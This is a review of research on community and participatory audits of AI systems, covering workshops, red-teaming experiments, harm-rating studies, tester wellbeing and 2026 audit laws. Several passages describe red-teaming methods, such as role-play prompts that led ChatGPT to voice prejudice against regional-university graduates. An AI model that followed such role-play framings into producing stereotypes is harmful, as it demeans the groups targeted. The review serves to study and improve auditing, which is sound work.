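*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop that Queer in AI organised at the EurIPS conference in 2025. The organisers divided 16 queer participants into four groups and gave each group a description of a different imagined system. Three of these were a therapy chatbot for young queer people, a free chatbot that chose advertisements according to what users confided, and a program that removed sexually explicit pictures from social media. The fourth group considered the people who label hateful material to train moderation software.

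None of the participants had formal training in auditing, but they worked in fields such as language processing, computer vision and AI policy. The workshop therefore provides little evidence about how people without technical knowledge would manage.

The groups sorted harms into four categories, which researchers had first developed for risks to children online:

- Content is what a system produces, promotes or removes. A therapy chatbot might describe being queer as an illness.
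- Conduct is behaviour that a system enables or makes normal, such as using someone's private disclosures to sell them things.
- Contact is about the connections that a system creates or breaks. A recommendation might reveal to a person's acquaintances that the person is queer.
- Contract covers the terms on which people use a system or work for it, such as a privacy policy that few users can understand.

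Each group had 30 minutes to apply these categories to five stages of a system's life, from defining the problem to evaluating the result. All four groups traced harms to the first two stages, when developers define the problem and collect data. Pranav and colleagues warn that the shared worksheet may have produced this agreement, since it gave every group the same stages and guiding questions. One question for the first stage was who had decided that the problem needed solving. The scenarios may also have influenced the groups, since Pranav and colleagues' summary of the one about labelling already mentions low pay and psychological harm.

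The four groups filled in the same worksheet, so their answers are not independent. The organisers could test how much the worksheet affected the answers by giving half the groups blank paper instead. They did not compare the groups with conventional auditors, and Pranav and colleagues present the workshop only as a proof of concept.

Although asked about harms, the group with the therapy chatbot said the chatbot might do more good than harm for someone in a hostile home who could not safely see a therapist. An audit of a real chatbot could test this by asking such users what other help they had. The workshop's other results are also best treated as hypotheses to test in an audit of a real product.

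### AI assistants for auditors

Park and colleagues tried giving some of the auditor's work to AI. In their prototype, one assistant suggests test messages, a second marks possible failures in the replies and a third drafts the report. The auditor decides which messages to send, which failures are real and what the final report says. A fourth assistant groups the finished reports for practitioners.

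In the experiment, 71 people tested a shopping chatbot with and without this help. With the assistants, the average success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person tried a wider range of attacks. But participants often accepted the marked failures and draft reports with little change, although Park and colleagues had meant them to make the final judgement.

This is a particular problem because the assistants and the shopping chatbot all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous food supplement because the model does not detect the danger, the assistant that checks its replies may miss it as well, and an auditor who relies on the assistant would then miss it too. The prototype could have people give their own verdict before seeing the assistant's, though this would save less time.

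Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners, who wanted to know which subjects the auditors had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix. The practitioners wanted evidence that the assistants themselves worked. The shopping chatbot existed only for the study, and the testers were trying to make it fail, so the exercise was closer to red-teaming than to a community audit. A community group could still use such an assistant to suggest questions or tidy up a report, while its own members judge the answers.

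### Who does the work

Tools such as WeAudit partly answer Galdon-Clavell and colleagues' objection to audits led by individual users, because they supply some of the knowledge that users may lack. But they could also make it easier for companies to shift the work onto those users, since a company that can get well-organised reports free from its users has less reason to pay testers.

Some of this work is hard to see. WeAudit's students tried about five sets of prompts for every report, so a company that paid only for reports would ignore much of their effort. MonitrLLM's students could win one of six $50 gift cards, an average of about $11.50 per student for two weeks, or less than $1.50 per report. Teachers in Hawai'i felt they had to double-check every answer from tools that were supposed to save them time. Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory AI & Social Justice*,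 warn that participation in AI projects is often brief and consultative, and may even hide labour.

Structured support could help because people already audit AI systems, often to little effect. A shared form would have made the scattered posts about ImageNet Roulette much easier to compare. People may also want to take part. All 17 participants in the workshops on SPARRA and SAM felt strongly that affected people should help develop AI. But they had agreed to attend a workshop on the subject, so their views can't be assumed to represent people who want a program that works but would rather not be involved.

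The burden a tool creates depends largely on who runs it. Rezk and colleagues paid their participants £40 for two and a half hours, which shows that researchers can pay people for their time and not just for the faults they find. Sharing power is harder, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a tool like WeAudit leaves practitioners to decide whether to act. They suggest that future versions also help users organise independently of the company.

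The objection is strongest against a tool that sends reports from unpaid contributors only to the developer, and much weaker when a community organisation runs the tool, keeps the evidence and divides up the work. People may prefer different tasks. Seven of the nine most frequent commenters in the WeAudit study wrote only one or two reports each, and some said they enjoyed discussing other people's findings more than testing. In the benefits example, the disability organisation could adapt MonitrLLM's form, pay its members to fill it in after ordinary conversations with the chatbot, and have its welfare adviser check the answers. This would let claimants contribute what they know without having to become auditors.

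## Experiments on who finds harm and what it costs them

Paying disabled claimants to test a benefits chatbot makes the most sense if they find harms that other people would miss. Many community audits rely on this assumption, but few test it. The Queer in AI workshop, for example, had no comparison group.

The claim covers the abilities to elicit a harmful answer, recognise that it is harmful, and judge how important the harm is, and a person can have one without the others. A benefits claimant may be good at eliciting a harmful answer because she knows what people in her position ask, but she may or may not be better than a welfare lawyer at recognising the harm. Someone who spots a dozen faults may not know which of them does the most damage.

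### Eliciting a harmful answer

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a large experiment run in January 2024 on an unnamed language model. The researchers worked at Google, mostly at its AI laboratory DeepMind. The model is now old, so its failure rate is of historical interest, but the comparison between testers is still useful.

The 225 testers, all living in the United States, held 8,360 conversations in English with the model. A program used a template to write each tester's instructions, which specified which safety rule to try to break, how hard to push and what sort of user to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group by race, gender or both. Testers chose only the topic. Half the attacks on a group came from its own members (the in-group) and half from other people (the out-group).

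In-group testers got the model to break a rule in 41% of dialogues and out-group testers in 35%. If the two groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time (p = 0.10). The true gap could plausibly range from 1 point in the out-group's favour to 13 points in the in-group's. When Weidinger and colleagues counted only the rule the tester had been told to break, the out-group did slightly better, with 29% against 26% (p = 0.30).

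Even the 6-point gap may have little to do with how well testers elicited violations. Separate raters judged only whether the model had broken the assigned rule, while the testers themselves noted whether it had broken any other rule. The 41% and 35% therefore probably depend partly on the testers' own judgments, and in-group testers could have scored higher by recognising more violations without causing more.

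The experiment also removed what may be affected people's main advantage, which is knowing what to ask. A claimant worried about losing her allowance would have had to follow the template instead of asking her own questions. Weidinger and colleagues compared their dialogues with real conversations that users had flagged as bad. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, but only 1% of the experiment's dialogues did.

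In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave testers more freedom. Many people in South Korea assume that anyone who attended a university outside the Seoul area is less able, and there is a derogatory word for such universities, *jibangdae*. Twenty students and graduates of these universities each had 45 minutes to make a chatbot express this prejudice. Most chose ChatGPT, and a few chose Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity, all of which were already in public use.

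Participants drew on their own lives. One had heard that parents in a certain area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. He asked ChatGPT to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then gossips about him to a friend. ChatGPT added insults that were not in the prompt, describing the tutor as shabby and lacking in confidence.

The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them (63%) successful. Several were sure that outsiders could not have written such prompts. They may be right, but no outsiders tried, and the participants judged their own attempts. Many of the prompts also told the chatbot to play a bigot, so they show that it will do so on request, but not how it treats a student who wants careers advice.

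### Recognising the harm

The evidence that affected people recognise more harm is stronger. Weidinger and colleagues had raters read the dialogues and decide, on a four-point scale, whether the model had broken the assigned rule. They usually matched raters to the group a dialogue was about, so that Black women rated dialogues about Black women, but deliberately mismatched some for comparison. In-group raters judged 45% of dialogues to break a rule and out-group raters 38% (p = 0.01). The gap was significant for hate speech (50% and 40%), but the gap for stereotypes (44% and 41%) could easily be due to chance.

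Advocates of community audits would not quite predict this, since they usually argue that insiders notice the subtler harms. The raters' written reasons fit that argument better. In-group raters more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Out-group raters more often excused the model because it had added a disclaimer, but they also more often blamed it for not challenging a user's prejudiced remark.

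The overall gap is probably smaller than 7 points. The paper gives the out-group's combined rate as 30%, 39% and 38% in different places. None of these fits the separate results, because the out-group flagged about 40% of one kind of dialogue and 41% of the other, so its combined rate must be 40% or 41%. That rate would reduce the combined gap to 4 or 5 points but would not affect the result for hate speech.

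Only 17% of the dialogues had raters from both groups, so the comparison is mostly between different dialogues, some of which may have been worse than others. The target groups also included men and white people, so in-group raters did not always belong to a group that faces discrimination.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) found that outsiders often see more harm in posts about a group than its members do, so people who flag more are not necessarily better judges. In the study, 828 Americans rated short posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and LGBTQ+ people. Three in-group and three out-group raters scored each post, which is a fairer comparison than one between different dialogues. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, and posts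 about Asian people as less toxic.

Suvarna and colleagues use "missed harm" to mean that outsiders accept a post that insiders find toxic, and "amplified harm" to mean that outsiders object to a post that insiders find harmless. Amplified harm was more common overall. But when the researchers put the posts into invented conversations, outsiders missed more harm on average. This may partly explain why Google's experiment, in which raters read long dialogues, had a different result.

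Some of the disagreement would have occurred even if the groups did not differ. If 70% of people in a group would call a certain post toxic, two panels of three people from that group, each deciding by majority, would reach different verdicts about 34% of the time. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, criticises comparisons between insiders and outsiders for treating insiders as if they all agreed. An auditor who recruits three members of a community may therefore get opinions that other members reject.

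A finding from South Korea shows that insiders can recognize harm in an answer that an outsider could easily read as sensible encouragement. When a chatbot described prejudice against regional universities as a fact of life and advised the participant to overcome it through personal effort, participants consistently judged the answer harmful because they felt it treated discrimination as their problem to solve.

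### Judging how much it matters

Several studies have asked people how severe a harm is. In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) showed about 2,200 people pages of image search results. Each person saw three pages that earlier research had identified as biased and one neutral page, of trees or flowers. People from marginalised genders or sexual orientations rated the biased pages as more harmful than other participants did, but people from marginalised races did not. People who often experienced discrimination also gave higher ratings, as did those with friends or relatives in marginalised groups. Familiarity with technology made no significant difference.

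Women gave higher harm scores than men in *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images. *PluriHarms* (2026) reports higher ratings from people who had encountered more abuse online, and lower ratings from men and from more educated or more liberal people. These studies show who gives high scores, but not who can help an auditor decide which faults to investigate. If an auditor has money to investigate only one of ten faults, someone who rates all ten as severe doesn't help them choose.

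Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, came closer to studying priorities. They gave 110 people descriptions of 13 public-sector systems, such as software that allocates housing or looks for fraud in immigration applications. Each person judged three systems, rating the risk of a mistake from 1 to 5, picking the groups it might harm from a list, and choosing the one group that developers should focus on. Before starting, participants watched a short video about bias and read sample answers from Eric, a fictional social worker.

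Jackson and colleagues compared these risk ratings with "expert-coded" ones, but the experts were the researchers themselves. The two sets of ratings were related, but weakly. Participants' ratings rose by an average of 0.14 points for each extra point of severity on the researchers' five-point scale, so participants would rate a system at the top of that scale only 0.56 points higher than one at the bottom.

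The researchers and participants disagreed most about software that evaluates teaching materials. The researchers gave it the lowest severity, 1, because they thought it unlikely to cause direct harm. Participants gave it an average of 4.00, higher than the 3.86 they gave housing allocation, which the researchers rated 5. Across the 12 systems with published averages, the correlation between the two sets of ratings is about 0.51, but it rises to 0.75 without the teaching software. The participants may not have been wrong, and the teachers in Hawai'i, who worried about how AI presents their islands to children, might have agreed with them.

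On average, participants found 51.6% of the groups on the researchers' list. They usually remembered race and national origin but often overlooked age, gender and parents. They named at least one listed group 81.5% of the time, but this figure is less informative because socioeconomic status was on the list for 10 of the 12 systems. A participant who always named it would have scored about 85%.

The researchers also report a gap between noticing bias and prioritising it. Participants picked veterans relatively often as a group at risk but relatively seldom as the group to focus on, and the reverse was true for poorer people. The researchers measured each difference with a standardised residual, which shows how far a count lies from what one would expect if the two questions produced the same pattern. The evidence is thin, because the largest residual reported was 1.52 and analysts usually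 take notice when one exceeds 2. The paper gives no p-value for the comparison as a whole.

Such a gap would not necessarily be a fault, because the first question let participants name as many groups as they liked and the second allowed only one. Someone who worries about both veterans and poor families would have to leave one out of the second answer.

Gender, age, income and minority status had no clear effect on the risk ratings. This leaves open whether affected people judge importance better than others, because the participants were crowd workers, most of whom had no stake in the systems. The analysis also grouped all minorities together, so a refugee judging immigration software counted the same as a gay man judging a pollution monitor.

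### What testing costs the testers

The South Korean study is the most detailed account of how this work affects the people who do it. Kim and colleagues warned in their advertisement that applicants might see offensive material about their education. Of the 117 people who applied, the researchers excluded seven who showed signs of post-traumatic stress and gave them details of counselling services. They chose 20 of the rest, all of whom had described earlier distress over the stereotype.

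Participants filled in psychological questionnaires immediately before and after the 45 minutes of testing. Distress rose sharply, with an effect size of 1.08, meaning the average increase was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a normal curve, distress would have risen for about 86% of participants. Negative feelings increased nearly as much (1.00), and participants also became more conscious of the stigma against them (0.71).

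Their regard for their own group fell (0.47), particularly their confidence that other people valued the group. This result only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and with six main measures, one borderline result could be due to chance. Their self-esteem as individuals and their positive feelings did not change significantly.

The interviews help explain the pattern. Participants knew that chatbots learn from huge amounts of human writing, so a chatbot's insult seemed to express what everybody secretly thought. One participant said it felt like "the whole world is speaking to me". Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. A participant whose attacks all failed still felt ashamed of having tried so hard to make ChatGPT call him inferior.

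Most participants were nevertheless glad they had taken part, and 14 wanted more than 45 minutes. They were proud of their skill and hoped their work would protect others. Several said they would trust chatbots less in future, a useful lesson for people who had relied on them heavily. The researchers who organised the sessions also interviewed the participants, who may have overstated these benefits out of politeness.

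The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the distress came from reading abuse about one's own group and how much would have come from reading any abuse for 45 minutes. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges that professional testers face disturbing material too. Kim and colleagues did not contact participants later to see how long the effects lasted, although none reported continuing distress in the week when free counselling was on offer.

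Staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress during the sessions and could stop them. Participants could leave at any time on full pay, and one finished ten minutes early. After the test, participants did a five-minute breathing exercise, followed by an interview and a debriefing that presented discomfort as a normal reaction. Everyone received the same safeguards, so nobody knows which of them helped.

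Kim and colleagues suggest that organisers of future sessions teach participants beforehand that a chatbot's confident tone is not evidence, and that they count good answers as findings. Counting good answers would have helped the participant whose attacks failed, and would give developers examples of answers that affected people find respectful.

A community audit of ordinary use should usually be easier on its members than this was. A benefits claimant who asks a chatbot whether she can work in a café does not have to invent insults about disabled people and then read how the chatbot builds on them. She may still have to revisit a bad experience with the benefits office, so an organiser should at least tell her what to expect and pay her in full if she stops early.

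### An experiment that would settle the claim

Kim and colleagues call for research that directly compares insiders and outsiders on effectiveness and psychological burden. No published study appears to have made this comparison on a live system with equal hours for both groups and blind judging.

Some projects have come fairly close to comparing what different types of tester find. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe a public red-teaming event that enrolled 457 US residents. They argue that diverse testers cover more kinds of harm but do not break down the results by type of tester. IMDA's 2024 contest in Singapore involved both experts and the public, but in separate phases and under different conditions. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, the study of AI assistants for auditors, reports no comparison between demographic groups among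 its 71 students, partly because some categories contained only one person.

The benefits chatbot would be a suitable subject. Researchers could recruit disabled claimants, people who have never claimed benefits, and professional red-teamers. Everyone would get the same training, the same pay and three hours with the chatbot. All three groups would work during the same weeks, so that any update affected them equally. Participants would choose their own questions, mark the answers they thought harmful and rank those answers by importance.

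Software would save every conversation, including those in which the tester saw nothing wrong. Judges would read them all in random order, without knowing who had written them. The number of different harms the judges found in a group's conversations would measure how well that group elicited harms. To measure recognition, the researchers would give all three groups the same set of conversations, some with planted errors, and count how many of the errors each group caught. To test how well testers judge importance, they could compare each tester's ranking with the income a claimant would lose by following the advice.

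Blinding would be imperfect because a tester's wording may reveal her group. The researchers could ask the judges to guess each tester's group and check whether the guesses were better than chance.

The choice of judges could also decide the result in advance. A panel made up only of claimants would favour testers who are claimants, and a panel of professionals would favour professional testers. Judges can check whether advice was wrong against the benefits rules, but they have no such rules for deciding whether an answer is demeaning. The panel should therefore include claimants, welfare advisers and outsiders, and the researchers should publish each group's verdicts separately.

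The experiment would need more people than the South Korean study. Suppose outsiders find an average of four different harms each and claimants find five, with a standard deviation of two in both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ (5 − 4)² ≈ 63

people in each group. Three groups would make 189 people and 567 hours of testing, about a third of the testing time in Google's experiment. With only 20 people per group, the researchers could reliably detect only a gap of about 1.8 harms.

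Averages would not be enough, because a group can find fewer harms and still be worth including. If the professionals found 40 different harms and the claimants found 25, including 12 the professionals had missed, adding the claimants would increase the total by 30%. A second team of professionals would also find some harms the first had missed, so the researchers should check whether the claimants added more than that team would.

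All the testers would fill in the same questionnaires about distress before and after testing. Half the claimants could first test the chatbot for prejudice against another group, and the rest for prejudice against disabled people, which would show how much more distressing it is to read abuse about one's own group. A fourth group, of claimants' friends and relatives, would also be worth adding. Kingsley and colleagues suggest recruiting allies to spare marginalised people some of the work. If friends and relatives found nearly as many harms with less distress, a disability organisation could offer them the most unpleasant tests and leave its members the questions that only a claimant would think to ask.

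## What developers and authorities do with the findings

Claimants who audit the benefits chatbot can't change the software themselves, so the audit helps them only if the vendor repairs the chatbot or the agency restricts or withdraws it. Outsiders rarely see what happens to users' findings inside a company, and most of the evidence comes from interviews with practitioners, the people who build, evaluate or manage AI products.

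### Why companies involve users and then hesitate

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 12 practitioners at nine technology companies. All 12 worked in the United States and had already involved users in testing for harm, for instance through focus groups, paid crowd work or reporting buttons inside a product. Eleven also helped the researchers sketch an ideal audit report.

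The practitioners turned to users partly because their fairness software produced overall scores that did not explain why people felt insulted. They had also seen their own teams miss problems. One team tried to understand how Black artists might see its recommendation system by writing profiles of fictional artists, but the profiles contained only what a group of white people imagined. Five practitioners also wanted to win arguments with colleagues. One said business owners dismissed graphs about unfairness but paid attention to users' bad experiences.

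Yet all 12 practitioners said they needed clear numbers before leaders and other teams would act on an audit. When developers asked one practitioner what percentage of users disliked a product's output, the practitioner had only a complicated story, which a product manager called "distracting and counterproductive". A community group therefore does best to send both numbers and stories. In the benefits example, the organisation could report that 50 of 200 everyday questions got wrong answers and add the account of a member who turned down a job because of a wrong answer.

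An overall failure rate can also hide problems affecting the people an audit is meant to help. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 10 of whom are blind, and it fails 6 of those 10 and nobody else. The overall failure rate is 0.6%, which few managers would worry about, but the rate among blind users is 60%. One practitioner told Deng and colleagues that ordinary crowd work discards the person who disagrees with everyone else, while in an audit that person may be the only one who noticed the problem. Another described a vicious cycle in which data scientists wouldn't approve a study of a new group without large-scale evidence, which didn't exist because the company had never counted that group among its users.

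Eight of the 12 said companies would, in practice, fix some users' problems before others'. One product lead blamed users' unequal "yelling power" and said the business team would put a large group of researchers from a major institution ahead of one user from a community college. Six worried about bad publicity. At one company, users had posted a model's worst output on social media instead of reporting it. A practitioner at another thought an audit report would be "extremely useful if it only goes to us". A community group that agrees to share its report only with the company gives up much of its power to make the company act.

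These practitioners cared about fairness and agreed to discuss it, and three of them did the work on their own initiative. Companies without such employees probably do less with what users tell them. The interviews are also several years old. The ten practitioners who reviewed WeAudit's reports more recently were judging another organisation's model. No study has followed real reports through a company and counted how many lead to a change.

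### From a finding to a remedy

A finding has to get through six steps. The community reports it, someone at the company or agency confirms it, a particular person takes responsibility for it, engineers make a change, the auditors test again, and the organisation tells the community what it did and why. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 26% of findings (0.8⁶) would get through all six.

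Auditors have many tools for measuring how AI systems perform but few for communicating or acting on what they find. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners at 24 organisations, including companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. They also classified 390 audit tools, counting checklists and statements of principle as tools. They found about five times as many tools for setting standards and measuring performance as for discovering harms, communicating results and campaigning for change. Only two tools helped auditors communicate their results, both by visualising datasets. Thirteen or fourteen (the paper gives both numbers) supported advocacy, including the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, where people who fight software-driven cuts to public benefits share resources.

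The researchers searched mainly in English and stopped collecting tools in September 2023, so the counts are out of date and may miss local work. A shortage of tools may not be the main obstacle, since anyone can write to a company without special software. The interviewees mentioned a lack of money, and one thought people who design audits should give equal attention to "the consequences and penalties". Ojewale and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 152 auditors, more than 65% of whom said the audited organisation had not committed to fixing problems within a set time.

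In the benefits example, the report should include the exact wording of each question, the date and the answer, so that the vendor can repeat the test. The engineer should ask each question several times before closing the report, because one correct answer does not show that the claimants were mistaken. If the chatbot gets a question wrong one time in four, a single retry will give a correct answer 75% of the time, and five retries will all give correct answers 24% of the time.

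The finding could easily go unaddressed at the third step, because the agency can blame the vendor, and the vendor can blame the company that built the underlying model. The disability organisation should probably address its report to the agency, which chose the chatbot and has a contract with the vendor, and send the vendor a copy. The agency could have the chatbot pass every question about work to a human adviser the day it receives the report, without waiting for a technical repair.

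A retest should include questions the vendor has not seen. The organisation could divide its 200 everyday questions at random, send 100 to the vendor and keep the rest. The system would have answered about 25 questions in each half incorrectly. If it later answers all of the vendor's half correctly but still gets about 25 of the reserved questions wrong, the vendor has corrected the examples without fixing the underlying fault. If it makes no errors on the reserved 100, its true error rate for such questions is probably below 3%.

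Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from computer security, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it if the company misses a deadline. The deadline would give practitioners time to fix the flaw and give users a way to respond if the company breaks its promise. But security researchers keep flaws secret because publishing them early can help attackers, while a wrong answer about benefits harms people for as long as they don't know about it. If 2,000 claimants a month ask the chatbot about work and a quarter get a wrong answer, about 1,500 people would be misinformed over 90 days of silence. The organisation could warn claimants immediately and hold back only its criticism of the vendor until the deadline.

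### Audit law in December 2026

None of the laws below requires a company to answer a community's own audit. Some give affected people information, and a few invite their views.

| Law | Status | Right to take part | Right to data | Right to a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring-tool law | In force | None | Public summary of the audit; on request, the type and source of data collected | None about the findings |
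| EU Digital Services Act | In force | None in a platform's official audit | For researchers who qualify | None for community auditors |
| EU AI Act, rights assessments | Postponed | Encouraged "where appropriate" | No general right to audit data | No duty to answer an audit |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; registration compulsory from 2029 | None | None | None |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 | Agency consults civil society groups "as appropriate" | None | None |

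New York City requires employers that use certain software to screen candidates to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and of each race or ethnicity. If it selects 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. A rejected applicant could cite the summary in a complaint but has no say in what the auditor tests. The audit doesn't have to compare applicants by disability or age.

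In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives researchers the access to platform data that earlier volunteer panels lacked. Being affected by a system does not give users this right, so a community group would usually need a research partner. The Act also makes the largest platforms pay for a yearly independent audit. If the result is not fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations and justify any it rejects. This duty to respond is close to what community auditors want, but their own reports do not trigger it.

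The EU's AI Act will require public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. They will have to identify the affected groups and plan for complaints and redress. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the Act only encourages these organisations to involve those groups, and that the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements while it completes standards and guidance. They want the EU to use the delay to make participation compulsory when a public body uses AI for decisions with serious consequences. The Act also lets people complain to a national authority and, for some high-risk decisions, ask for an explanation. Europeans can still request their personal data under the GDPR.

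California's governor signed two audit laws on 9 September 2026. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires a state agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" audit, one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor must be independent of the company, list the audit's limitations and suggest remedies where appropriate. The auditor delivers the report to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Members of the public can use the register's website to report misconduct by an auditor, but not harm by the AI system.

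A disability organisation that tests a chatbot's answers from outside would probably not need to register, because it would not examine the vendor's internal controls. This is less clear if the organisation hires an expert to judge whether the vendor complies with a state law.

The second law, SB 813, creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, and the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) confirms that no developer has to undergo an audit. Working groups on standards must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the law reserves no seats for people affected by AI systems. Approved organisations will report each year on their methods and funding, but have no duty to publish their findings.

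Other states' laws can be stricter with developers. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Illinois passed a law in July requiring yearly outside audits of the major developers of the most advanced models. These audits will not necessarily cover a hiring tool or benefits chatbot that another company builds on such a model.

California gives individuals more rights under SB 947, a law that isn't about audits. It bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). If an employer relies mainly on software, a human must corroborate the result, and the worker must receive a notice and, on request, a description of the data used. The governor signed the bill at the end of September (*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation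 AI Worker and Consumer Protections*, 2026). Workers could start to look for a pattern by comparing these descriptions, though a description contains less information than the records.

### Participation for show

Critics call it "participation washing" when a company invites affected people to a workshop, photographs them and changes nothing. Auditors interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues worried about exploiting or tokenising the people they involved. A practitioner in the earlier interviews said that a company risks "ethics-washing" if it collects reports from marginalised users and does not act on them.

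It is difficult to say what share of participation is for show. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 projects in which affected people, their representatives or frontline staff could influence an AI system. Only six were participatory audits. The collection includes only projects whose public documents describe some way for participants to influence decisions, so it leaves out many of the emptiest exercises and can't be used to estimate that share. Mushkani graded the evidence A for 98 projects, B for 8 and C for 25, but good evidence that participants had a way to influence decisions does not establish that they changed one.

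Organisations can ask people about a system's purpose before they build it, which weakens one excuse for late consultation. In 85 of the projects in the collection, people took part while the organisers were still defining the problem, compared with 57 in which they took part in evaluation. Many projects involved them at both stages. The projects are unusually well documented and were found mostly through English and German sources, so they may not be typical.

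Ragnedda and Ruiu, who want audits to cover that purpose too, warn of "bias laundering", in which an institution turns a political choice into a technical target, has an auditor check the system against it, and presents the result as proof of fairness. Their remedy is a "power test" with four questions:

- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the computers?
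- Who benefits, and who bears the cost of errors?
- Who can contest a decision and get it corrected?

California's covered audits would answer few of these questions, since they examine whether a company has the controls that state law requires. In the benefits example, an auditor could find the vendor's paperwork in order without asking why the agency replaced advisers with a chatbot. But an institution could also fill in a power test as a formality, so the questions help only if someone outside the institution can dispute the answers.

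Defenders of participation can reply that outsiders can check whether an agency has kept a specific promise. Mushkani proposes that every project document the stage at which people took part, who they were, which decisions they influenced, and how their views reached those decisions. An audit agreement could go further and commit the agency to answer every finding within 60 days, with reasons for any it rejects. If the claimants submitted 40 findings and the agency fixed 22, rejected 10 with reasons and ignored 8, anyone could see that it had failed to answer 20% of them and could judge whether its reasons for the 10 rejections were sound.

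A duty to respond doesn't guarantee a serious response. An agency could reject all 40 findings with the same paragraph, or promise only what it already planned to do. Still, a public record makes it harder to use participants' names as an endorsement. Amsterdam's welfare clients did not stop the Smart Check pilot, but their objection is on record, so the city can't claim they supported it.

### What makes an organisation act

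Publicity can work quickly on a company that fears losing customers. Instacart ended its price tests 13 days after volunteers' results appeared, but a federal inquiry had become public in between, so publicity may not have been the only cause. Publicity puts less pressure on a prison service, because prisoners cannot switch to another provider. It also favours people who already have an audience, which is again the problem of "yelling power".

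Regulators can demand records that volunteers cannot get, and some can impose fines or order changes. But they choose their own cases and may take years. The Dutch student-grant audit led to compensation after the agency opened its records and the government accepted responsibility, and outside auditors can seldom count on both.

Courts can order a remedy for particular people and force a company to disclose evidence, but lawsuits are expensive and auditors can be sued too. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that the legal work needed before launching a single data-collection tool was "insane". The journalist would have preferred an exemption from US computer-crime law to the kind of platform access the EU offers, and expected platforms to find ways to make that access useless.

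Official audits may also help companies defend against lawsuits. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. An injured person can therefore still argue that the approved auditor tested the wrong thing, and might use a community audit as evidence.

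An institution that buys an AI system can set conditions that no regulator has imposed. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that public contracts guarantee access to documents, records of changes, incident reports and independent testing. They also want contracts to state whether the institution can switch supplier or shut the system down without losing essential data. StateScoop reports that California has begun to require AI vendors that seek state contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content. In the benefits example, the contract could set a maximum error rate for questions in claimants' own words and let the disability organisation run the test. Such conditions work best if the agency sets them before it signs, because afterwards the vendor can charge for changes or refuse them. They don't help people who use a chatbot that no institution has bought for them.

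Voluntary cooperation by the company is the quickest way to get a problem fixed, and it can give auditors data they could not collect themselves. But the company decides which auditors to let in. An auditor at a civil society group complained to Ojewale and colleagues that companies usually let in people who are "willing to say nice things" about the technology. A written right to publish, agreed before the work starts, would remove some of the pressure to be favorable.

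Nobody appears to have compared these methods by presenting similar findings to different companies and agencies in different ways. Published cases also tend to be ones in which the findings led to some action, so they make every method look more effective than it is. For the benefits chatbot, the contract seems the best place to start, because the agency pays the vendor and can refuse to renew. If the agency refuses to act, the claimants can take their evidence to a regulator, a court or the press.
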